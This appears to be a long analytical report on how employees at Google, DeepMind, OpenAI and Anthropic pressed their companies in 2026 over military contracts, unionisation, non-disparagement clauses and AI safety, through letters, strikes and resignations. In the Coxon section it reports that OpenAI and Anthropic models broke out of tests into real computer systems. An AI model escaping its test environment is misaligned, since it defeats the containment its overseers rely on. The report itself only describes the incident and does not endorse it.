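In April Google was close to a similar deal, and more than 600 employees asked Sundar Pichai to stop it. The signatories included over 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. They wanted Google to refuse all classified work, because harmful uses could occur on a secret network without employees' knowledge. This demand went further than the two limits in the joint letter.

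At the end of the month Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its main AI model, on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", as Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI, by then part of SpaceX, accepted similar terms. Hassabis had made Google's general case for such work a year earlier, when the company dropped its pledge. Some of DeepMind's London staff responded by seeking union recognition.

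### The dispute in late 2026

The government had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. She also blocked the government-wide ban. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that her ruling still lets the Pentagon choose another supplier, but does not let it punish a company beyond the contract in dispute.

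On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

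The Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90% of its classified work had moved to other companies' models, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were now running in the Maven Smart System. The programme had replaced a second company that objected to its terms, eight years after Google's staff forced their company to leave Maven.

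### What had changed since 2018

One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage had always come from "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough". This is close to the second condition, the one for an effective threat.

The value of the contracts does not explain why this became harder, since on that measure employees should have had about as much leverage as before. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Robotics Chief Caitlin Kalinowski Resigns Over "Rushed" Pentagon Defense Deal* puts OpenAI's contract at $200 million, the same as Anthropic's. Even if all of that were profit, losing 134 employees at a cost of $1.5 million each would cancel it out. The comparable figure for Maven was 167 employees.

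But by April 2026 a company that refused also had to expect punishment. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. If refusing costs $2 billion and each departure costs $1.5 million, refusing is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 1,334 departures, more than the number of people at both companies who signed the joint letter. Competition for researchers makes departures more expensive, which lowers that threshold. At $15 million per departure, preventing 134 would again be enough, but few of the signatories can have been that expensive to replace.

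Anthropic's estimate may be too high, since a company suing over its losses has reason to emphasise them. In March, Amodei assured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the vast majority of them were unaffected, and by June Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply. But Google's managers could not know in April how the courts would rule or how Anthropic's business would fare, and a cautious manager would have allowed for the worst outcome.

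Fear of retaliation explains Google's decision less well than it might seem to. Google dropped its pledge a year before the government punished anyone, and Hassabis said he wanted to work with governments. The government's treatment of Anthropic probably reinforced a choice Google's leaders had already made. It also gave them an answer to employees who thought refusing would do the company little harm.

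Competitors also agreed to take the work sooner than in 2018, when Google's withdrawal delayed the Pentagon. In 2026 the Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI on the day its talks with Anthropic failed. Replacing the software took longer. The Pentagon had ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by 2 September, but apparently missed that deadline by about a month. Michael admitted that relying on one model had been a mistake. Having several suppliers will make the next company that refuses easier to replace.

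The spread of these contracts also weakened some employees' threats to leave. Under the first condition, a moral objection to staying counts only to the extent that leaving would resolve it. A Google engineer who objects to all classified military work gains little by moving to OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon, and not much by moving to Anthropic, which helped the Pentagon with operational planning. An engineer who objects only to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons could move to Anthropic with a clear conscience. Threats to leave should therefore have been more credible from signatories of the joint letter, which made a narrower demand, than from signatories of the letter to Pichai, but neither group announced that they would leave.

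Finally, fewer employees signed. About 5% of Google's full-time staff had signed the Maven letter, while the nearly 1,000 who signed in 2026 were about 0.5% of the workforce of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Nimbus dismissals may have frightened some employees out of signing, and about half of the first 450 signatories of the joint letter did not make their names public, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. But Google had dismissed people for a sit-in, not for signing a letter. Some employees may also have agreed with the contracts, and the number of signatures does not show how many held back for either reason.

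### Voice across companies

Unlike the Maven letter, the joint letter tried to counter an argument that managers can always make, that if the company refuses a contract, a competitor will take it. The signatories thought the Pentagon was using this fear to divide the companies, and wrote that the strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

Whether they were right depends on what a company gains by accepting alone. Suppose Google and OpenAI are in what game theorists call an assurance game, where each would prefer to refuse if the other does too. If both refuse, the Pentagon has to accept their limits or do without their models, so neither falls behind. Each company then only needs to be confident that the other will refuse, and a letter that provides this confidence could change the outcome.

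Now suppose a company gains most by accepting when its competitors refuse, because it gets their business. Knowing that a competitor will refuse then makes accepting more attractive. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and sharing information does not solve it. OpenAI's behaviour looks more like this second case. Altman knew that Anthropic had refused, because Amodei had announced it, and he signed the next day. OpenAI's request that the Pentagon offer everyone the same terms counts somewhat against this reading, but those terms still included "all lawful purposes".

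The letter also showed only what some employees wanted, when executives needed to know what other executives would do. The signatories expressed a hope but did not say what they would do if it was ignored. They addressed only two companies, although the military might need only one willing supplier. Worker groups made similar demands of Microsoft and Amazon, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reported, but such a campaign would have had to include xAI too. A conditional promise to stop work or resign, binding once enough people at every company had joined, would have put much more pressure on executives, though it would also have been much harder to organise.

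Still, voice across companies is harder to overlook than exit. The employees stay in their jobs and make the same demand at every company, whereas Hirschman's dissatisfied customers merely moved from one bad firm to another.

Employees can also try to change the conditions that all the companies face. In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Dean, filed a court brief in support of Anthropic. They argued that punishing the company would damage American competitiveness in AI, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. They signed in a personal capacity, and their employers had little reason to mind. If the courts eventually stop the government from punishing companies that refuse, every AI company will risk less by conceding to its employees, and the next petition will have a better chance.

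### Did Anthropic's staff influence its refusal?

Neither of Amodei's public statements mentions employees. In January, before Hegseth's ultimatum, he had already warned that a powerful AI system could read a country's communications and list everyone who disagreed with the government. Anthropic had never allowed the two uses in its Pentagon contracts, so he was defending existing terms. All this suggests that the decision came from the company's leaders.

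But the longer version of the game also predicts a lack of visible pressure when employees are powerful. Anthropic had recruited many people by promising to be more careful than its competitors. Amodei knew from his own departure from OpenAI that if he accepted the Pentagon's terms, he could lose some of them, along with the reputation that attracted new ones.

Amodei at least wanted his staff to understand the decision. On 27 February he wrote them a long, angry post about the negotiations. The post leaked, and he apologised for its tone. In a passage that Lovely quotes, he told them that the Pentagon had offered near the end to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase, about the analysis of "bulk acquired data". He would have had less need to explain why he had refused even that offer if he had expected no reaction from his employees.

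Amodei most likely refused because he thought the two uses were wrong, and his employees' views probably made it harder for him to back down. If so, their role was similar to that of OpenAI's staff in November 2023, who were most powerful when they wanted the same thing as their chief executive. The Pentagon dispute cannot show how much influence Anthropic's employees have when they disagree with him.

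## The union campaign at Google DeepMind, 2026

In 2026 some of Google DeepMind's London staff turned to British labour law to get a permanent say in how Google uses their work. Neither petitions nor the promises Google made when it bought the company had given them one.

### What the founders won in 2014

DeepMind's founders probably had more leverage before they sold the company than anyone there has had since. Google could not buy DeepMind without their agreement, and they had a much higher offer from Facebook. They used that leverage to get promises from Google about military use and an independent ethics board.

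These promises required little of Google in 2014, when DeepMind was a small research company best known for software that taught itself to play Atari games. By 2026, keeping the first promise would have meant refusing to put Gemini on the Pentagon's classified networks. A company can break a promise once keeping it becomes a burden, unless somebody can enforce it, and the founders had no obvious way to do so after the sale.

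When DeepMind's leaders tried to separate from Google in 2017, they could still threaten to resign, but Google would have kept the company and its research. In the terms of Nash's bargaining formula, the sale of DeepMind had greatly improved what Google would get if they reached no agreement, and the leaders settled for higher pay.

### From the members' vote to the application

The union campaign began after Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. In the spring of 2026, DeepMind employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted by 98% to seek recognition, meaning that Google would accept the union as their representative in negotiations. On 5 May the CWU published a letter asking Google to recognise it jointly with another union, Unite. Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) lists the staff's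 demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the American military
- the return of the pledge on weapons and surveillance
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds

Some reports have made the vote sound broader than it was. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, writes that DeepMind's researchers voted to unionise, while a DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "there has been no vote to unionize". The Communication Workers Union's own statement, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), makes clear that only its members at DeepMind voted. It gives the percentage but not the number of members, so the result is little evidence of what everyone else at DeepMind wanted.

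Google refused recognition on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. The talks failed, and on 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in *WIRED*, quotes both sides on the talks. John Chadfield of the CWU said management had left them to its personnel staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith throughout and had listened to both supporters and opponents of a union.

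The organisers have mostly stayed anonymous. Two of them told Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that they had borrowed this approach partly from a Serbian student movement that had no public leaders. After the Google walkout of 2018, the few people whose names were widely known suffered for it. More recently, Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* reports that a DeepMind engineer has taken legal action against Google, claiming that it unlawfully dismissed them for using internal forums, emails and flyers to criticise its work for the Israeli military.

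### How statutory recognition works

If a British employer refuses to recognise a union voluntarily, the union can use a six-stage legal procedure to force recognition.

1. The union asks for recognition, and the employer has 10 working days to reply.
2. If the employer refuses but offers to negotiate, the two sides have 20 working days for talks, which they can agree to extend, as Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains.
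3. If the talks fail, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, which decides whether the application may proceed. The union has to show some support. The membership test has long been 10% of the staff concerned, or about 100 people at DeepMind.
4. The two sides try to agree on the bargaining unit, the group of employees for whom the union would negotiate. If they cannot, the committee decides.
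5. If most of the unit already belongs to the union, the committee can declare it recognised without a ballot. Otherwise the staff normally vote.
6. The union and the employer agree on how they will negotiate. If they fail, the committee can impose a method that the courts will enforce.

The DeepMind unions reached the third stage in November. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that staff would be voting soon, but no date was public. A ballot is likely but not certain, because the committee could reject the application or recognise the unions without a vote. A union can also abandon its application, or reach a voluntary agreement that makes the rest of the procedure unnecessary, according to the official note *Application Withdrawn*.

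It is also unclear how many people the unions would represent. The CWU refers to "over 1,000 workers" at DeepMind's London offices, Steinhorn gives 1,200, and *WIRED* reported about 1,000 in product-focused roles. The exact number depends on the bargaining unit, so the union's figure is the safest for now.

That stage can take time. The CWU's technology branch is also seeking recognition for the British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, but the two sides could not agree on which managers to include in the bargaining unit. According to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026), the committee scheduled a hearing for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November. In another case, a transport union applied for recognition at a telecommunications company on 8 May 2026. The parties agreed on a bargaining unit, but on 30 July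 the committee was still ruling on whether the application was valid, according to its *Validity Decision* (2026). At that pace, the DeepMind application would reach the same point in early February 2027.

Winning a ballot has become easier. A union now needs only more yes votes than no votes. Under the older rules, the yes votes also had to equal at least 40% of the whole bargaining unit. DeepMind's organisers hope that more than half of the 1,200 staff will vote. If 601 did, 301 yes votes would be enough, while the older rules would have required 480. But a union that won with 301 votes would have a legal right to negotiate but little leverage, because managers could see that three-quarters of the staff had not voted for it.

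### Pay, hours and holiday

The campaign's main difficulty is that the law only requires an employer to negotiate with a recognised union about pay, hours and holiday, and the staff's published demands concern none of these.

Google has emphasised the limit from the beginning. Its spokesperson said it had declined a request "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", as quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). According to Steinhorn, management now argues that staff may not negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on. The unions also know about the limit. In an earlier campaign for recognition across Google's British workforce, after the layoffs of 2023, the questions they answered for staff included "Isn't recognition for just pay, hours & holidays too limiting?", in Unite's *Campaign for union recognition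 at Google launched*.

Google seems to be right that the committee cannot make it negotiate about ethics. But the two sides can agree to discuss more than the law requires, and once Google has to negotiate about pay, the unions could offer to accept a smaller raise in return for a right to refuse military work. A researcher who cares strongly about the issue might like that bargain, but a union has to win votes from the average member, who may prefer the raise.

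Some of the demands would also last better than others. British collective agreements are legally binding only if they include a written clause to that effect, so Google could later abolish an ethics body it had agreed to, much as it let the board promised in 2014 lapse. A right to refuse projects could be written into each employee's contract, and Google could not simply withdraw it. Staff also have some reason to want oversight from outside the company. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs department, and that critics fear for the team's independence.

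A right to refuse would protect an engineer's conscience much better than it would restrain Google. An engineer can decline to adapt Gemini for a targeting system, but Gemini is a general-purpose model, so anyone who improves its reasoning improves it for every customer, including the Pentagon. Google can also ask a colleague to do the work an engineer refuses.

Ordinary union demands, such as job security, might still help the campaign by attracting people who do not care about military contracts. In the United States, the Alphabet Workers Union has organised Google's staff and contractors since 2021. In July 2026 its members rallied for job protections outside Google's headquarters. Nearly 100 people attended and delivered a petition with more than 4,500 signatures, asking Google, among other things, to offer voluntary departures before dismissing anyone (TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500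 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026)).

That is more than seven times the number who signed the April letter against classified work. The result fits poorly with Hirschman's claim that public causes produce more voice than private ones. But he assumed that people with private complaints could go elsewhere, and an engineer who fears layoffs across the industry may have nowhere better to go. Signing a request for job security is also safer than asking your employer to give up a government contract.

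A new right for unions to enter workplaces came into force on 30 October, with fines of up to £500,000 for employers that keep refusing access. Three days later Prospect, a third union competing with those already at DeepMind, announced an agreement allowing it to recruit in Google's British offices, where more than 7,000 people work. Stan reports that Prospect wants enough members to seek recognition of its own and negotiate over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. Google has not agreed to negotiate with a union.

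### Research strikes

DeepMind's organisers have also raised the possibility of "research strikes", in which staff would keep their jobs but withhold their research. Hirschman placed customers' boycotts on the border between exit and voice, because the customers stop buying but promise to return if the company changes. A research strike is similar, and it changes both of the conditions that a threat to leave has to meet. For a strike, they become roughly:

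chance of winning × moral cost of staying > lost pay + risk of retaliation

expected cost of lost work > concession cost

For a strike, the first condition no longer includes exit cost or loyalty. The hypothetical researcher on $500,000 a year would lose $350,000 by moving to a rival, but a month on strike would cost her about $42,000 in pay, and she would keep her unvested shares and her colleagues. If she would give up only $100,000 to avoid the contract, she would not resign over it, but she might strike for a month if she thought the chance of winning was better than 42%. Loyalty may even make her more willing to strike, since she could try to change the company without leaving it.

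In other respects a threat to strike is less credible than a threat to resign. An employee who resigns ends her part in the contract whether or not anyone else resigns, but a strike ends it permanently only if it succeeds. This makes the free-rider problem worse. The calculation above assumes that the strike depends on her, but she could let others lose a month's pay and still benefit from the result. Strikers also have to decide again each week whether to continue.

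The second condition is harder to meet per person. Suppose a researcher's work is worth $1 million a year and Google doesn't pay her salary while she is on strike. Her absence then costs Google about $42,000 a month. A strike by 600 such people would cost it $25 million a month and would have to last eight months to outweigh a contract that brought in $200 million of profit. At the invented replacement cost of $1.5 million per person, 134 resignations would also outweigh the contract. But many more people might be willing to strike than to resign.

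These figures would be far too low if a month's delay let OpenAI or Anthropic take Google's customers. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who has since resigned from DeepMind, told Steinhorn that AI systems need continuous maintenance and that their makers "cannot afford strikes". In 2020, Belfield had made much the same argument about online services. But the argument applies best to the engineers who keep a service running. If researchers stopped work, Gemini would still work the next morning, and Google employs other researchers outside London. Liguori also said that a strike was not close.

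Under British law, a union does not need recognition to call a strike, but its members are legally protected against dismissal only if it ballots them first and the dispute is mainly about their own employment. A strike for the right to refuse certain work would probably qualify. A strike to make Google end its contracts with Israel might look political, and would be much riskier. Granting the right to refuse would also cost Google less than ending the contracts, so it seems the demand a strike is most likely to win, though it would do less to change what Google sells.

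### Sofia Liguori's resignation

Liguori supported the union campaign but decided to leave before it produced a result. She had joined DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes how Liguori learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government, while on maternity leave during the war in Gaza.

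She tried voice first. Soon after returning in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues to ask how a team devoted to "AI for good" could avoid discussing Nimbus. A senior manager refused her request to raise it at a team meeting. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against "aggressive language". In 2018, by contrast, thousands of people had used Google's internal forums to organise.

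In April 2026 she signed the letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work, but Google made its agreement with the Pentagon. The next day she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday, in what *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) calls a "personal sick-out". There is no sign that this one-person research strike put any pressure on Google, which could do without her for six months.

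She resigned on 20 October with a letter urging colleagues to "stay human". By then she objected to more than the military contracts. She wrote that she no longer expected DeepMind's technology to have a net positive effect on society. She described her own work on power grids to Breese as "building the nice face of the devil". She was not working on a military project, so a right to refuse one would not have kept her at DeepMind.

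Liguori told Breese that there was value in fighting from the inside, but that the mental toll had become too great. When she left, the union lost a committed supporter just before it applied for recognition, a loss to those who stayed that Hirschman would have found familiar. But what she said after leaving had more effect on Google than anything she is known to have done as an employee.

### A lifelong ban on criticism

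Liguori's contract contained a non-disparagement clause that barred her from criticising the company for the rest of her life. She told the BBC she had decided to ignore it. OpenAI had put departing employees' equity at risk if they refused to sign such a promise. DeepMind's researchers had already agreed to theirs when they took the job, so they risked being sued if they broke it. Liguori had always been prepared for Google to dismiss her, but said "being sued by Google is different".

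Her interviews led other British employees to check their own contracts, where they found similar clauses. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), drawing on a *Washington Post* report of 3 November, says that dozens joined an internal discussion, some referring to George Orwell's *1984*. Within about two weeks of her resignation, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. Google confirmed that it had recently removed the post-employment ban from contracts for new staff.

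A clause like this works mainly on people who never test it. Once Liguori had broken it publicly, Google could either sue a new mother for objecting to a war, which would have spread her criticism much further, or show everyone that it would not sue. Google lost almost nothing by giving up the clause, compared with what it would have lost by giving up a contract. The timing suggests that she caused the promise, but her colleagues' protest and the approaching union application may have contributed. It is less clear that she caused the change for new staff, which Google may already have been planning.

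The employees who raised the issue were not satisfied, because the clause remained in contracts they had already signed. They wanted Google to delete it instead of promising not to use it. Their caution is understandable, since Google had reversed its position on weapons and a later executive could withdraw this promise too. British law protects some people who report wrongdoing, even after they leave, but not all public criticism. Someone who objects to a lawful military contract only on moral grounds may have no protection.

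By 1 December the company was also considering amending the old contracts, according to Steinhorn. Employees also told her that management had become "timid" towards the union since the publicity. These employees and Liguori all support the campaign and have reason to describe it as succeeding. Google says staff already have internal channels for raising concerns about safety and responsibility.

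Google has conceded nothing on the military contracts themselves. It maintains that its work for Israel is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads", and says that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Liguori objects that the contracts do not guarantee that oversight. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, she told Bloomberg while still an employee that management had responded to such worries by asking staff to trust the leadership.

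## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic six weeks before Sofia Liguori left DeepMind. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and his posts had more than 170 million views within ten days. Losing one recent recruit did Anthropic little harm, so any effect his resignation had must have come mainly from what he said publicly.

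### What Coxon wrote

Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on GPT-4o, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* (2026). He moved to Anthropic in May 2026. At both companies he worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when the model learns from large amounts of text. His job was to make models more capable, whereas Jan Leike and many of the others who left OpenAI in 2024 had worked on safety.

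Coxon resigned on Tuesday 8 September, after four months. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any of their shares vest, so he left with none. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he kept his shares in OpenAI, which probably made it easier to leave the industry.

In his posts, which Mathrubhumi printed, Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build "self-improving superintelligence", AI that could improve itself and was far more capable than people. He said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. He called this a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", and said that preventing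 a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Coxon's criticism of Anthropic was milder than the headlines suggested. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he told Axios he had not seen the company compromise on safety, and told *WIRED* that it was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. He feared that competition would eventually force even a careful company to cut corners.

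### The colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend), replied within a day that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

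Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but not about Anthropic's conduct. He wrote that it was "trying its best" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He also gave a longer timeframe than Coxon, who had written of the end of the decade.

Anthropic did not respond publicly at first. It later told *WIRED* that it had always acknowledged both the benefits and dangers of AI, and pointed to its research on how models reach their decisions. It had also argued that developers needed legally enforceable ways to coordinate how they develop and release powerful models. Coxon wanted something similar, beginning with an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict the use of AI to improve AI.

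### What came before and after

- **June 2026:** Anthropic proposed a mechanism to enforce and monitor an optional slowdown in AI development, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*.
- **July:** OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders, signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Nolan gives a later total of more than 1,300.
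- **7 September:** Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026)).
- **8 September:** Hours before Coxon's posts, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. OpenAI, which had just released its GPT-6 Astra model, told reporters that it had been training a much more powerful one since 28 August.
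- **9 September:** Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development (Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026)). His Republican colleague Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" at about the same time.
- **16 September:** CNN reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had agreed to Dario Amodei's proposal to place independent watchdogs inside AI companies, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). By then the leaders of several AI companies were calling for a global slowdown, according to CBS News' *Risk of AI "going rogue is very real* (2026).
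- **29 September:** Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on AI with the White House. Companies had also been discussing whether to audit one another, and the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI, as Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that month.
- **1 October:** OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information.

### What the resignation can be credited with

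Much of what looks like a response to Coxon had begun before he resigned. Anthropic had been proposing a collective slowdown since June, and both companies had already paused some of their work after the escapes. Anthropic had also said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. On 9 September it published a new assessment of its models' break-ins, in which it admitted it had been too sure of what the models believed. Despite its date, the assessment was probably under way before Coxon resigned, because Anthropic had first searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, which it could hardly have done overnight.

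Pachocki and Clark also gave their warnings before Coxon posted his, so he cannot have prompted them. All three may have been reacting to the same things, such as the escapes and what they knew of the next models.

The clearest effects are the replies from Hubinger, Marks and Benton, who probably would not have said the same things publicly that week without Coxon's posts. Coxon also brought the subject to many people who had never followed it, and gave politicians a reason to comment immediately. He probably affected the timing of Sanders's announcement more than its substance, since Sanders was already working on legislation.

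Coxon's part in the agreement on watchdogs and the White House accord is harder to determine. On 4 September President Trump deflected a question about AI safety and talked about beating China, but before the end of the month he had signed an accord with the companies. In December Reuters reported that the six signatories had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Coxon may have contributed to this change, but so may the escapes, the coming midterm elections and public anger about data centres. Amodei was also calling for mandatory government vetting of advanced models before Coxon resigned.

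OpenAI moved towards regulation too. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California, and its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that researchers at the company claim some of the credit for the change. OpenAI attributes its positions to how fast its technology is advancing. The shift had started by August, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53.

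Neither company announced that it would train models more slowly because of Coxon. In Zvi Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's October prospectus still treated a slowdown as something for the whole industry.

### The resignations of February 2026

Seven months earlier, at least four prominent people had left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI noisily within about a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). The best known was Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research. On 9 February he posted a two-page letter with footnotes, warning that "the world is in peril". The letter had about a million views in two days.

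Two days after Sharma's letter, the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in a *New York Times* essay. She objected to the company's advertising plans because people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs without expecting anyone to use the information to sell them things (CNN, 2026). Two xAI co-founders also left that week, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

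Seniority cannot explain why Coxon had a much larger audience than Sharma, who ran a team. Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, drew 6.1 million views when he explained his resignation in 2024, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the same risks. Coxon was the least senior of the four. His kind of work may have widened his audience a little, since people expect safety researchers to worry but may be more surprised when someone who makes the models stronger says he is frightened of them.

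The clarity of Coxon's message seems to have mattered more. His claim that the people building AI thought it might kill everyone was easy to understand. Sharma wrote that the peril came from "a whole series of interconnected crises", which he did not list, and referred readers to a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism", as Gizmodo noted with some amusement. He also said that people at Anthropic were under constant pressure to set aside what mattered most (The Decoder), but a journalist or senator could not easily tell what he wanted anyone to do about it.

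But Leike and Hitzig had also made clear charges. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, though Coxon's had about 28 times as many views. Lichtenberg's list of notable safety departures since 2023 leaves out Hitzig, although her complaint was the most specific of the February group. A clear charge may be necessary to get this much attention, but it evidently isn't enough.

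The support of colleagues who stayed was new. Outsiders can suspect a former employee of criticising a company out of a grudge, but they could not say that of Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and was responsible for the research in question. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport found the replies more shocking than the resignation (Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). However, the attention could also have prompted the support, since colleagues have more reason to comment on a widely read post.

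Coxon credited the timing, citing the models' recent escapes. Lichtenberg adds that Americans had turned against the industry for other reasons. In February and March, just as Sharma left, polls first found a majority opposed to data centres. By September, at least 71% opposed having one nearby. People who already disliked AI companies for raising their electricity bills may have been more willing to believe something worse about them.

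The warnings from Pachocki and Clark help test this explanation because they came within about a day of Coxon's. Both men were more senior than Coxon, but neither caused nearly as much stir. Clark had written that he was "honestly not sure" whether things were moving too fast, and Pachocki expected companies to slow down of their own accord. Neither gave up his job. The timing therefore seems to have helped a blunt warning from someone who resigned more than it helped the cautious ones.

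Luck and preparation may account for some of the rest. Coxon had given the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted. Lichtenberg also cites research on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. Small accidents can start a cascade. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so 170 million views do not make Coxon's warning more credible than Sharma's. Only one resignation has drawn this much attention, so nobody can separate the causes with much confidence.

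### Resignation as public voice

Coxon had already gone, and at the invented price of $1.5 million, replacing him would have been trivial for a company that investors had valued at $965 billion in June. A public resignation works by informing people outside the company, so the condition for an effective threat becomes:

expected cost of outsiders' reaction > concession cost

The outsiders include customers, investors, possible recruits and governments. If Coxon had made investors value Anthropic 0.1% lower, the loss would have been $965 million, more than 600 times the cost of replacing him. Even employees who are easy to replace can therefore have this kind of leverage if outsiders believe them and care.

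Coxon told outsiders very little that was secret. The heads of AI companies had said for years that the technology might be catastrophic, and many people took this for advertising. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes the critics' view that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would suit them. Coxon supplied evidence that the fear was sincere. The critics' explanation applied poorly to him because he had given up his Anthropic shares. Some might have thought him a bitter former employee, but that would not explain why colleagues agreed with him.

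This evidence is limited because sincere people can be wrong about the risk, and because Coxon gained a public reputation that will help him find other work. He also still owned OpenAI shares, although he had criticised OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic.

Public voice does not remove the cost to a company of making a concession. Daniel Kokotajlo got OpenAI to abandon its exit terms in 2024, and Liguori's interviews led Google to stop enforcing its ban on criticism. Both had far smaller audiences than Coxon, but the companies gave up very little. Coxon wanted them to slow down the work on which their valuations depended.

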